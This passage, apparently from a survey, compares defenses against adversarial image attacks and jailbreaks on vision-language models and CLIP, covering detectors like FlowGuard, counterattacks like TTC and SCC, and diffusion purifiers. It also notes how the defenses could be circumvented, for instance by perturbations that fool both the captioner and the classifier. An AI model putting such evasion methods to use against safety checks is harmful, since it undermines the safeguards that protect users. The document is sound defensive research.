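False alarms do much less harm here than in CIDER, because a flagged image still gets a caption. In a test with 95% clean images, about 43% of the flagged images were clean. The main drawback is the added time. An image that leaves after the first stage takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 with no defense, while one that goes through the whole process takes 22.9. The average in that test was 3.8 seconds. SmoothVLM, an earlier defense that also compares answers for altered copies, takes 52.7 seconds per image.

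The captions help less with detection than with repair. An attacked image counts as detected only if both stages flag it, so the first stage alone must have flagged at least 91.2% of attacked images in every test. The second stage only reduces the number of clean images that go on to the language model.

All of VALD's captions are derived captions, and agreement between them is useful only if the copies don't share an error. In one failure, a noisy photo showed two motorcycles, but most of the captions mentioned three, so the final caption did too. An attacker can also prepare for a particular kind of alteration. With crops alone, VALD scored 0.359 against M-Attack, no better than the 0.360 without a defense. It scored 0.673 with the mixture of alterations and 0.707 with blur alone. The attacker had planned for crops but not for blur, so these results don't show how VALD would perform against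 an attack on the full mixture.

A defender can also vary the text and leave the image unchanged. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to reword the user's question in several ways and split each version into smaller questions, each about one visible fact. It does this without access to the image, so altered pixels can't influence the new questions, though they can still affect the answers. The VLM answers all the questions, and a vote or another call to a language model combines the answers. Rewording may weaken an attack optimized for one wording, but if the attack has changed how the VLM interprets the whole image, the answers could all be wrong in the same way.

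### Comparing predictions with and without the image

A model can also answer the question without looking at the image, which gives a prediction that altered pixels can't affect. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, use this in FlowGuard, a jailbreak detector that they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. FlowGuard runs the victim model three times:

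- with the question and no image, which gives the prediction P_text
- with the image and a neutral prompt, "Describe this image", which gives P_image
- with the image and the question together, which gives P_both.

Each prediction is a list of probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Yeon and colleagues chose the first token because it often already shows whether the model will comply or refuse. Checking ten tokens improved detection only slightly and took about ten times as long.

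FlowGuard condenses the three predictions into four numbers:

- Visual uniqueness, D(P_both ‖ P_text), measures how far the image moves the prediction away from what the question alone suggests. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- Textual uniqueness, D(P_both ‖ P_image), measures how far the question moves it away from what the image alone suggests.
- Redundancy, 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image), measures how far the question and the image lead to the same prediction. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference between 0 and 1.
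- Synergy, (H(P_text) + H(P_image))/2 − H(P_both), measures whether combining the two makes the model more certain. H is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

For example, suppose the question alone leaves four equally likely tokens and the image alone leaves two. The entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, which average 1.5. If the question and image together leave only one possible token, the entropy falls to 0 and the synergy is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. If together they leave four equally likely tokens, the synergy is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which means the model became less certain after combining its evidence. Yeon and colleagues expect harmless inputs to have positive synergy and attacks to lower it.

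No single number is enough to detect an attack. High visual uniqueness, for example, is normal for a question like "What animal is this?", which a model can hardly answer without the image. FlowGuard learns which combinations of these numbers are usual from 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions. It uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points that quickly end up alone as unusual. FlowGuard needs neither examples of attacks for training nor the model's weights, but it does need the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

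On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FlowGuard lowered the success rate of two pixel attacks from 51.0% to 6.1% and from 56.2% to 6.4%. It lowered the success rate of an attack that optimizes both the image and some added text from 96.0% to 8.7%. For many-shot jailbreaking, a text-only attack that puts dozens of invented dialogues before the harmful request, the rate fell from 58.4% to 14.2%. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless requests. It also worked with GPT-4.1-mini, which returns only the most likely tokens and their probabilities. The average attack success rate on that model was 10.4%.

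Other methods did nearly as well against the pixel attacks. In the same tests, CIDER lowered the two success rates to 11.2% and 12.8%. ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption and answers again if the model classifies its first answer as harmful, lowered them to 6.7% and 7.9%. So a caption derived from the suspect image can still be useful. It probably loses much of the precise pixel information that a jailbreak depends on, and the model answering from it no longer receives the image.

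FlowGuard's advantage is larger on ordinary requests. On VizWiz, LLaVA's accuracy was 56.2% without a defense, 53.8% with FlowGuard, 38.1% with MirrorCheck and 35.2% with CIDER. Yeon and colleagues attribute the losses with MirrorCheck and CIDER to errors in the reconstructed images when the original photo is of low quality. They built their own versions of both methods, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their version of CIDER took 8.5 seconds per request, while CIDER's developers had measured about one extra second. But CIDER's developers also found a large loss on ordinary questions, so the problem is probably real.

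FlowGuard's results also suggest that agreement between image and question is a poor measure of safety. VLSU is a benchmark that includes requests whose harm only becomes clear when image and text are read together. On VLSU, redundancy alone had an area under the curve of about 0.32, meaning that the attacks tended to look more normal than the harmless requests. A detector that simply rewarded agreement would therefore have done worse than chance on this benchmark, even without an attacker optimizing for agreement. Synergy alone scored above 0.88 on the attack benchmarks.

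## Can text guide a counter-perturbation that undoes an attack?

A counterattack tries to cancel the attacker's perturbation with a second one. This second perturbation doesn't have to be invisible, because the defender can add it just before classification and discard the altered image afterwards. Choosing its direction is hard because the defender doesn't know the true class to move the image towards, whereas the attacker knew it and could move the image away. The class-name prompts might serve as a guide, but the first counterattack for CLIP did not use them.

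### Moving away from the suspect embedding

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), which needs no training and no second model. It looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel i,

where x is the suspect image and f is CLIP's image encoder. In other words, TTC looks for the small change that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is now. It searches with projected gradient descent, the same method that attackers use. The reference point is the suspect image's own embedding, which the attack may have corrupted. No prompt appears in the formula, and text enters only when CLIP compares the counterattacked image with the class prompts in the usual way.

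Moving a clean image away from its correct embedding would do harm, so TTC first tests whether to intervene. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, an effect they call "false stability". Their explanation is that the attack has already pushed the image in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive there, and random noise has almost no component in that one direction. TTC uses the effect as follows:

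1. It adds random noise n of up to 4/255 to each pixel and measures the relative shift of the embedding, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, it treats the image as clean, and CLIP classifies the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, it takes two steps that increase the distance from the original embedding, or five steps against stronger attacks.
4. It averages the perturbations from all the steps and gives later ones more weight. With two steps, the last one gets about 87% of the weight.

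Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with a ten-step attack. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know about the counterattack.

| Attack budget | Robust accuracy, CLIP alone | Robust accuracy, TTC | Clean accuracy, CLIP alone | Clean accuracy, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.7% | 39.2% | 61.5% | 59.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 61.5% | 56.0% |

Random noise of the same size as the counterattack reached only 3.9% against the weaker attack, so nearly all of the improvement comes from optimizing the perturbation.

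The main alternative is to retrain CLIP on adversarial images. The best of three such methods in the same tests reached 28.8% robust accuracy at 1/255, but its clean accuracy fell to 42.3%. A defender can also add TTC to a retrained model, which raised one such model's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%.

TTC greatly reduces accuracy on some clean images, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. A defender doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be, so Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps. Raising the threshold for τ from 0.2 to 0.4 involved a similar trade-off. It increased average robust accuracy at 1/255 to 44.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 47.8%.

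### Away from the wrong place, but towards what?

*ATAC* points out that TTC's objective rewards only distance, so even a successful counterattack may not move the image towards the right class. In the earlier two-class example, "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" is at (0, 1) and the attacked cat picture is at (0.6, 0.8). The points (0.8, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.94) are both about 0.28 away from the attacked picture, so TTC's objective gives them the same score, even though CLIP would label the first "cat" and the second "dog".

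TTC still recovers many labels, probably because an attack depends on precise pixel changes that a strong counterattack disrupts. But the recovery is unreliable. *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the counterattacked embedding often ends up close to the most similar wrong class, such as "wolf" for a picture of a dog, and that the result can change if someone mirrors the image or adds a little noise.

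### How Self-Calibrated Consistency uses the class prompts

Liu and colleagues propose Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC), which the International Conference on Machine Learning included in its 2026 programme. SCC keeps TTC's counterattack, adds a term based on the class prompts, and averages CLIP's scores over slightly altered copies of the image, known as views. It works in five stages:

1. **Warm-up.** SCC runs a short counterattack on the suspect image that only increases the distance from the original embedding, as TTC does. This takes five steps and uses no text.
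2. **Comparison with the prompts.** It makes two views of the resulting picture, one of them mirrored and both with slight noise. It compares each view with every class prompt and averages the scores.
3. **Pseudo-label.** It converts the averages into a probability pₖ for each class k. The most probable class is the pseudo-label ŷ. SCC also combines the text embeddings tₖ of all classes, weighted by their probabilities, into a target t_soft = Σ pₖtₖ.
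4. **Guided counterattack.** It returns to the suspect image and searches for a new perturbation, this time with the target as a guide.
5. **Classification.** It adds the new perturbation, makes two views of the result, averages their scores and returns the class with the highest one.

The target is "soft" because it can contain more than one class. SCC first sharpens the probabilities by squaring them and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the warm-up gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which become 69% and 31%. The target is then 0.69 × (1, 0) + 0.31 × (0, 1) = (0.69, 0.31), which favours "cat" but keeps some weight on "dog" in case the first guess is wrong.

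The guided counterattack solves

maximize 4 × [cos(f(x + δ), t_soft) − max cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)] + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

where the maximum inside the brackets covers every class k except the pseudo-label, and no pixel may change by more than 4/255. The expression in brackets is the text term. Its first half pulls the image towards the target, and its second half pushes the image away from whichever other class is most similar. The rest is the square of TTC's distance. SCC starts the search at the unchanged suspect image, where the distance is zero and a tiny step in any direction hardly affects its square. The text term alone therefore sets the direction of the first step, and the standard version takes only two.

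Averaging over views deals with the second weakness, the sensitivity to small changes in the image. Suppose "cat" scores 0.40 in both views of a cat picture. In one view "dog" scores 0.50 and "wolf" 0.20, and in the other these two scores are swapped. Each view gives a wrong answer, but "dog" and "wolf" both average 0.35, so "cat" scores highest overall. This works only if the views lead to different mistakes, so averaging wouldn't help if "dog" scored 0.50 in both.

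### The pseudo-label can be wrong

The text term steers the image towards whatever class the warm-up suggests. In the two-class example, if SCC skipped the warm-up and took its pseudo-label directly from the attacked image at (0.6, 0.8), the label would be "dog". Ignoring the soft mixture, the text term would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the counterattack would raise it by moving the image even closer to "dog".

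Now suppose the warm-up first moves the picture to (0.75, 0.66). "Cat" scores 0.75 and "dog" 0.66, so the pseudo-label is "cat". For the suspect image, the text term is now 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the counterattack can raise it only by moving the picture towards "cat". The full objective gives the following scores for the two points that TTC could not tell apart:

| Embedding after the counterattack | CLIP's label | TTC's distance, squared | SCC's objective if the pseudo-label is "cat" | SCC's objective if the pseudo-label is "dog" |
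|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | cat | 0.08 | 4 × 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.88 | 4 × (−0.20) + 0.08 = −0.72 |
| (0.35, 0.94) | dog | 0.08 | 4 × (−0.59) + 0.08 = −2.28 | 4 × 0.59 + 0.08 = 2.44 |

The text term breaks the tie decisively, but it can do so in either direction. Although both prompts are clean text, CLIP chooses between them using a version of the suspect image, so the attack may affect the choice. The pseudo-label is in effect a one-word caption derived from that image.

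Liu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step increases the text term, apart from a negligible error. But the proof measures progress against the pseudo-label, not the true class. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the same result means the counterattack makes the mistake worse.

Text guidance can work badly when its target is poor, as two older defenses show. Xing and colleagues adapted both from ordinary image classifiers to CLIP. Anti-Adversary pushes the image closer to the prompt it already matches best, which is usually the wrong one for an attacked image. It reached a robust accuracy of 12.0% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 0.5% at 4/255. Hedge Defense uses the prompts for all classes without choosing one, and reached 13.8% and 1.2%. TTC, which uses no text in its objective, reached 39.2% and 20.6%. The methods differ in other ways, such as the number of steps, but these results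 show that adding clean prompts to a counterattack doesn't necessarily help.

Liu and colleagues also tested SCC with better guidance. Instead of the pseudo-label, they used CLIP's prediction for the original image before the attack, which a real defender wouldn't have. Average robust accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.6%, but the effect varied a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | SCC with its own pseudo-label | SCC with the prediction for the clean image | CLIP's accuracy on clean images |
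|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 65.4% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 76.7% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 48.6% | 85.1% |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 70.0% | 47.5% | 52.0% |

On Food101 and Oxford Pets, better labels recover nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on clean images. The counterattack is evidently strong enough to move most of these pictures to the right class, and SCC fails mainly because it can't identify that class. Clean text about the individual picture could help identify it. A caption that names the dish would make the classifier unnecessary, but a vaguer one, such as "dessert at our hotel", could still rule out many wrong classes. Liu and colleagues did not test captions.

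CLIP's low accuracy on clean images helps explain the fall on PCAM. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and CLIP is right on 52% of clean images, which is close to chance. After the attack it is wrong on almost all of them, so a defense that reversed every answer would score nearly 100% on attacked images without being able to recognize a tumour. This effect probably contributes to SCC's 70.0%, since its accuracy on clean PCAM images is only 54.4%. The predictions for clean images don't have this advantage, because they are right only about half the time. This explanation doesn't work for CIFAR-10, where CLIP classifies most clean images correctly, so the quality of the labels can't be the only factor.

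### How much does the text term add?

SCC does better than TTC against the attacks that Xing and colleagues used. Its average robust accuracy on the same 16 datasets is 51.7% at 1/255 and 27.9% at 4/255, versus 39.2% and 20.6% for TTC. It also loses less clean accuracy, staying above 60% in both settings. SCC scored 49.4% against a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255, and TTC scored 38.2%. At 4/255, SCC did worse than TTC on only two of the datasets, PCAM and the satellite images of EuroSAT.

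The improvement was larger for BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. On six medical datasets at 1/255, average robust accuracy was 0.1% without a defense, 10.6% with TTC and 34.0% with SCC. Clean accuracy was 44.9% without a defense and 44.6% with SCC.

These totals combine the effects of text and views. Liu and colleagues separated them by switching each part off, again on the 16 general datasets at 1/255:

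| Version | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text term nor views | 39.2% | 59.7% |
| Text term only | 39.8% | 60.3% |
| Views only | 48.0% | 59.8% |
| Both | 51.7% | 60.2% |

On its own, the text term adds 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy, while using multiple views of the image adds 8.8. Adding the text term to the views gives another 3.7 points. Text therefore helps, but most of the improvement over TTC comes from the views.

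The pseudo-label probably explains why the text term does so little by itself. The warm-up is essentially TTC, so without the views its label should be right about as often as TTC's answer, and a counterattack towards that label will mostly reproduce that answer. The defender's budget of 4/255 is also four times the attacker's in this test, and changes of that size can easily alter CLIP's prediction, so moving an image to the pseudo-label's class is not evidence that the label is right. The text term is more useful if averaging over views produces a better label.

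Other tests by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. Varying the weight of the text term between 1 and 5 changed robust accuracy only mildly. Using two to four views instead of one improved it sharply, but further views added little. Adding more noise to the views also raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

Liu and colleagues also inserted random words into the class prompts, which lowered the robust accuracy of a counterattack. The wording of the prompts therefore matters, but CLIP also uses these prompts to choose the final label. The random words could have lowered accuracy at that step, so the test provides little evidence about how useful text is for guiding the perturbation.

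SCC is fast enough for ordinary use. Liu and colleagues measured 0.0125 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 for TTC, which is a surprisingly small difference given that SCC runs a warm-up and then a second counterattack.

### Corrections that need no text

If text were essential for finding the right direction, methods that use only the image should do worse than SCC. The simplest of these averages CLIP's predictions over mirrored and cropped copies of the image, without any counterattack. Xing and colleagues tested this with nine views and measured a robust accuracy of 33.3% at 1/255, which varied by about 4 points between runs, and 7.8% at 4/255. Averaging alone therefore gives some protection against weak attacks but little against stronger ones.

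ATAC corrects the image's embedding directly and leaves the pixels unchanged. It makes five copies of the suspect image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and measures how each copy's embedding differs from the original's. These differences tend to point in many directions for clean images but line up for attacked ones, presumably because each alteration weakens the same perturbation. ATAC shifts the embedding along the line of the mean difference only if the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and that mean exceeds 0.85. Text is used only afterward, when CLIP compares the resulting embedding with the class prompts.

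R-TPT, another defense in the comparison below, adjusts the text instead of the image. For each suspect image, it tunes the prompts so that CLIP's predictions for 64 altered copies become more confident, and then combines the predictions of the copies that seem most reliable. The tuned prompts are no longer clean text, because they depend on the suspect image. R-TPT is also slow, taking 916 seconds for 1,000 images according to *ATAC*, compared with 21 for TTC and 18 for ATAC.

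*ATAC* reports results for 13 of the 16 datasets. The figures for SCC below are averages of its published scores on the same 13. All the tests used the same version of CLIP and ten-step attacks that took no account of the defense.

| Method | Use of text before the final classification | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | None | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| TTC | None | 38.0% | 19.7% |
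| SCC | Prompts guide the counterattack | 50.3% | 27.7% |
| R-TPT | Prompts adapt to the image | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| ATAC | None | 60.0% | 80.9% |

ATAC scores highest at both budgets without text guidance. But its score at 4/255 is strange, because it is higher than both its score against the weaker attack and CLIP's 62.6% accuracy on clean images from these datasets. In Country211, the task is to name the country where a photo was taken. CLIP alone is right on about 15% of clean images, while CLIP with ATAC is right on 66% of attacked ones, a gain too large to come from ATAC making CLIP better at recognizing countries.

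According to *ATAC*, the direction in which an attack moves an image contains information about the true class. This is because a standard attack is untargeted, so it moves the image away from the true class without aiming for a particular wrong one. ATAC can recover this information by estimating the direction and reversing it. A larger budget makes the direction clearer, which is why a stronger attack can be easier to correct.

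The paper tests this explanation by changing the attack on six of the datasets, with a budget of 4/255. ATAC's robust accuracy was 81.4% against the standard attack. It dropped to 54.1% when the attacker stopped as soon as CLIP misclassified the image, and to 35.4% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. Both of these lower figures are below CLIP's accuracy on clean images from these datasets, which is about 61%, while the 81.4% was above it. These attackers still didn't account for ATAC, but their images contained less information about the true class.

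Most of ATAC's lead at 4/255 therefore depends on the type of attack. TTC and SCC may benefit from the same leak, as SCC's result on PCAM suggests, but Liu and colleagues do not report a targeted attack, so it is unclear whether ATAC would still beat SCC against one. SCC averaged 27.3% on the same six datasets, but against the untargeted attack, so that figure isn't comparable with ATAC's 35.4%.

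*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* improves TTC more directly. Its method, Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC), makes several altered copies of the image and moves each one away from its own embedding. It then estimates how corrupted each copy is by altering it again and measuring how far the embedding shifts. A larger shift leads to a stronger counterattack, whereas TTC counterattacks only if the shift is small. The two rules are compatible because TTC measures the response to small random noise, while MAC also uses blur, colour changes and geometric distortions. An attacked image can be unusually stable under small random noise but unusually unstable under these other changes.

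MAC adjusts the strength of its counterattack gradually instead of choosing between full strength and none. It then averages the similarity scores of all the copies, as SCC does with its views, but no prompt influences the direction of the counterattack.

On Caltech101, MAC reached a robust accuracy of 80.6% and TTC 26.3% against a 100-step attack with a budget of 4/255. SCC scored 54.4% at the same budget, but against a ten-step attack. The set-ups probably differ in other ways too, since TTC's clean accuracy was 90.5% in the MAC experiments and about 86% in those by Xing and colleagues. The scores of MAC and SCC are therefore not comparable. Comparing MAC with TTC is more informative because both faced the same attack, and it shows that a counterattack can improve greatly without guidance from text.

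## Can text guide the purification of an image or its embedding?

Purification tries to remove the attacker's perturbation, whereas a counterattack leaves it in place and adds a second one. A purifier can work on the pixels or on the embedding that an encoder computes from them. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, as CIDER does for detection. Many of these models can also generate images from text, so a defender can use text to influence what the purified image shows.

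### Drowning the perturbation in noise

Diffusion models are good at removing random noise, but an adversarial perturbation isn't random. Diffusion purification therefore adds so much random noise that the perturbation hardly matters, and then removes both together. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in three steps:

1. It mixes the suspect image with random noise.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps and fills in lost detail with whatever is typical of the images it learned from.
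3. The victim model classifies the result.

The first step computes

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n,

where x is the suspect image, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise level t rises. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063. With ᾱ = 0.9, the mixing shrinks these changes to 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise is then about five times as large as the perturbation, but the main shapes in the picture remain visible.

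*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing the noise level. Too little noise may leave part of the perturbation intact, while too much also hides details that identify the class, and the diffusion model may fill in the wrong ones. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet photos with an attack budget of 8/255. Its purifier uses noise levels from 0 to 1,000.

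| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 200 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 250 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Going from level 100 to level 250 gained 9.0 points of robust accuracy and cost 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

One response is to choose the noise level separately for each image. DiffCAP, introduced in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), does this by looking for the smallest sufficient amount of noise. But *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that estimating the noise level from the input added no robustness on web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents read.

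Text might also ease the trade-off by letting the defender use more noise without losing the class, provided that the words are right. For example, if heavy noise has wiped out a cat's face, the words "a cat on a sofa" could keep the diffusion model from filling in a dog.

Published robustness scores for diffusion purifiers are often too high, whether or not the purifiers use text. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites experiments showing that the robustness gains were overestimated. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack tends to overestimate these purifiers' robustness because it can't get useful gradients through the purification.

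### Captions as a guide for the denoiser

Singh and Subramanyam (2023), in *Language Guided Adversarial Purification*, presented what they believed was the first purifier to use language. Their method, LGAP, gets its text from the vision-language model BLIP:

1. BLIP captions the suspect image.
2. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, and LGAP adds noise to these.
3. A diffusion model removes the noise. The caption enters the network through its attention layers at each step and steers the result towards pictures that fit the words.
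4. A decoder turns the result back into pixels, and the image classifier labels it.

Singh and Subramanyam trained the CIFAR classifiers for 15 more rounds on purified clean images, but did not retrain BLIP or the diffusion model. This extra training takes much less computation than training a classifier on adversarial images from the start.

In the tests below, the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier.

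| Dataset and budget | Attack | Clean accuracy with LGAP | Robust accuracy with LGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent | 58.7% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Projected gradient descent, ten steps | 69.1% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 69.1% | 57.1% |

Without a defense, robust accuracy was 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so LGAP recovers most of the labels. It lowers clean accuracy from 95.8% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.8% to 69.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier did better against AutoAttack than against ten steps of projected gradient descent, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. Apparently, an attack's strength against an undefended classifier doesn't reliably predict how much of its effect survives purification.

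These results don't show that the captions help. Singh and Subramanyam don't report testing the same purifier with an empty caption, and a purifier that uses only images did better on both CIFAR datasets. It scored 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Singh and Subramanyam point out that its developers trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 iterations, whereas LGAP uses a general diffusion model. That may well explain the difference, but how much the text contributes is still unknown. LGAP also used much less noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so there was less lost content for a caption to restore.

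### What happens if the attack reaches the captioner

In one of Singh and Subramanyam's examples, an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a ship. BLIP's caption for the attacked picture still contains the word "truck", so the diffusion model gets the right guidance. As with Multi-Shield, this works because the attack targeted only the classifier. But the caption differed from the one BLIP wrote for the original picture, so the attack had some effect on BLIP too.

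LGAP therefore relies on a caption that BLIP generates from the input image. An attacker could search for a single perturbation that makes the classifier predict "ship" and BLIP generate "a ship in a harbour". The diffusion model would then remove the perturbation but might add features of a ship. This could be worse than a failed purification without text, because the false class would no longer depend on fragile pixel changes. The image would look more like a ship, possibly also to models that the attacker never considered.

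LGAP would work the same way with clean text, such as a photographer's own caption, but Singh and Subramanyam used only captions from BLIP.

Lei and colleagues argue that attacks on captioning models can make the generated prompts inaccurate, so they guide their purifier, One Step Control Purification (OSCP), with an edge map instead of text. An edge map is a line drawing that marks where brightness changes sharply. OSCP computes it with the Canny edge detector, a fixed procedure from 1986 that uses no trained network.

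OSCP uses consistency distillation, which trains a diffusion model to turn a noisy picture into a clean one in a single step. Lei and colleagues trained the model on adversarial perturbations as well as random noise. OSCP takes about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet photo, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure. When AutoAttack targeted the classifier at a budget of 4/255, OSCP reached a robust accuracy of 74.2% and DiffPure 73.0%.

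Edge maps avoid one weakness of captions, since there is no captioning model to fool. But OSCP computes its edge map from the suspect image, so the attack can still affect the map. Some attacks, such as DeepFool, mostly change pixels along the edges of objects, and these changes might show up in the map. A small perturbation can shift or break a few lines, but it is unlikely to turn the outline of a truck into that of a ship. An edge map is therefore harder to falsify than a caption, but it contains less information because it shows shapes without naming them.

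The edge map adds only a little to OSCP's accuracy. On 500 ImageNet photos, it raised robust accuracy from 72.6% to 75.0% and clean accuracy from 74.0% to 76.8%. With a diffusion model not trained on adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.2%, a difference of four photos. These tests compare using an edge map to using no guidance, so they don't show whether an accurate caption would do better.

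### Purifying the embedding instead of the pixels

CLIP classifies an image by its embedding, so a defender can also purify the embedding instead of the image. Zhang and colleagues do this in CLIPure, which needs no captions or extra training.

They justify the choice with a formula for what they call purification risk, R. They treat an attack as a gradual process that leads from a clean image to an adversarial one, and purification as a process that leads back. The risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two processes, so it is zero if purification exactly retraces the attack. Zhang and colleagues derive the lower bound

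R ≥ ½ E[‖∇ log p(x_adv)‖² σ² Δt] − KL(p(x_adv) ‖ p(x_clean)).

Here p(x) is the probability of an image x among clean images, σ is the strength of the random noise in the process, Δt is a short time interval related to the size of the perturbation, and E is the average over adversarial images. The first term is large if the probability changes steeply around adversarial images. The second measures how clearly adversarial images differ from clean ones, and a large difference lowers the bound. Purification is therefore most promising when the probability changes smoothly and adversarial images differ clearly from clean ones.

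Zhang and colleagues argue that CLIP's embedding space meets both conditions better than pixels do. They attacked CLIP with AutoAttack on 512 ImageNet images and estimated how likely the clean and attacked versions were. The divergence between the two groups was several orders of magnitude larger when they used CLIP's embeddings than when they used pixels, where even an advanced diffusion model could hardly separate the groups.

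This is weaker support for the idea than it seems. A lower bound gives only the smallest value the risk could have, and the actual risk may be higher. Since the risk can't be negative, a bound below zero adds no information. An attack on CLIP has to change the embedding a lot while changing the pixels very little, so it is to be expected that attacked images stand out in the embedding space. An attacker who took the defense into account could look for a wrong embedding that seems normal.

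### How CLIPure updates an embedding

CLIPure treats purification as a search for a more typical embedding. It works in four steps:

1. CLIP computes the image embedding z, and CLIPure divides it by its length to get the direction u = z/‖z‖.
2. CLIPure estimates log p(u), a measure of how typical this direction is of clean images.
3. It moves the direction uphill with the update u ← u + η ∇ log p(u), where η is the step size, and scales the result back to length 1.
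4. After ten such updates, CLIP compares the result with the class prompts as usual.

The scaling matters a lot. When Zhang and colleagues updated the embeddings without it, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

The two variants of CLIPure differ in how they estimate log p. Both use the blank prompt "a photo of a.", which has no class name. CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity between the image and the blank prompt, so text alone guides each update. In a plot by Zhang and colleagues, the blank prompt lies in the middle of the class prompts, so it represents a photo of no particular class.

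The blank prompt is clean text, but it is the same for every image. It can guide an embedding toward that of an ordinary photo, but it can't help determine whether the photo shows a cat or a dog. Information about the class has to come from what the attack left intact in the embedding, or from a model that has learned what clean embeddings look like.

For CLIPure-Cos, the gradient has a simple form. If b is the embedding of the blank prompt, scaled to length 1, the update is

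u ← u + η (b − cos(u, b) · u).

In the earlier two-class example, "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" is at (0, 1), and the attacked cat picture is at (0.6, 0.8). The blank prompt should be equally similar to both classes, which puts it at (0.707, 0.707). Its similarity with the picture is 0.99, so the gradient is (0.707 − 0.99 × 0.6, 0.707 − 0.99 × 0.8) = (0.113, −0.085). Zhang and colleagues use a step size of 30, which turns the gradient into a change of (3.39, −2.55). The new position is (3.99, −1.75), or (0.92, −0.40) after scaling. CLIP would now label the picture "cat", which is correct. But CLIPure doesn't stop after one update:

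| | Attacked picture | Untouched picture |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.80), dog | (0.80, 0.60), cat |
| After 1 update | (0.92, −0.40), cat | (−0.40, 0.92), dog |
| After 2 updates | (0.43, 0.90), dog | (0.90, 0.43), cat |
| After 10 updates | (0.26, 0.96), dog | (0.96, 0.26), cat |

Zhang and colleagues describe this oscillation in a revised version of their paper. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the current direction, so a very large step turns the embedding by almost 90 degrees and the next step turns it back. After ten steps, an even number, the embedding ends up fairly close to where it started. This explains why CLIPure-Cos hardly affects clean accuracy, but also why the updates do little to repair an attacked embedding.

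A smaller step size wouldn't help in this example, because the attacked picture would approach the blank prompt from the "dog" side and stay on that side. Each update only rescales the embedding and adds or subtracts some of the blank prompt. If all classes are equally similar to the blank prompt, this changes all their scores in the same way and can't put a different class first unless it reverses the whole order, as the odd-numbered updates do here. Real class prompts are not all equally similar to the blank one, so some labels may change even though the text contains no information about the picture.

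CLIPure-Diff has more to work with. It uses the prior from DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that OpenAI trained to generate CLIP image embeddings from text. CLIPure-Diff adds noise to the suspect embedding and lets the prior predict that noise, with the blank prompt as its text input. The estimate is

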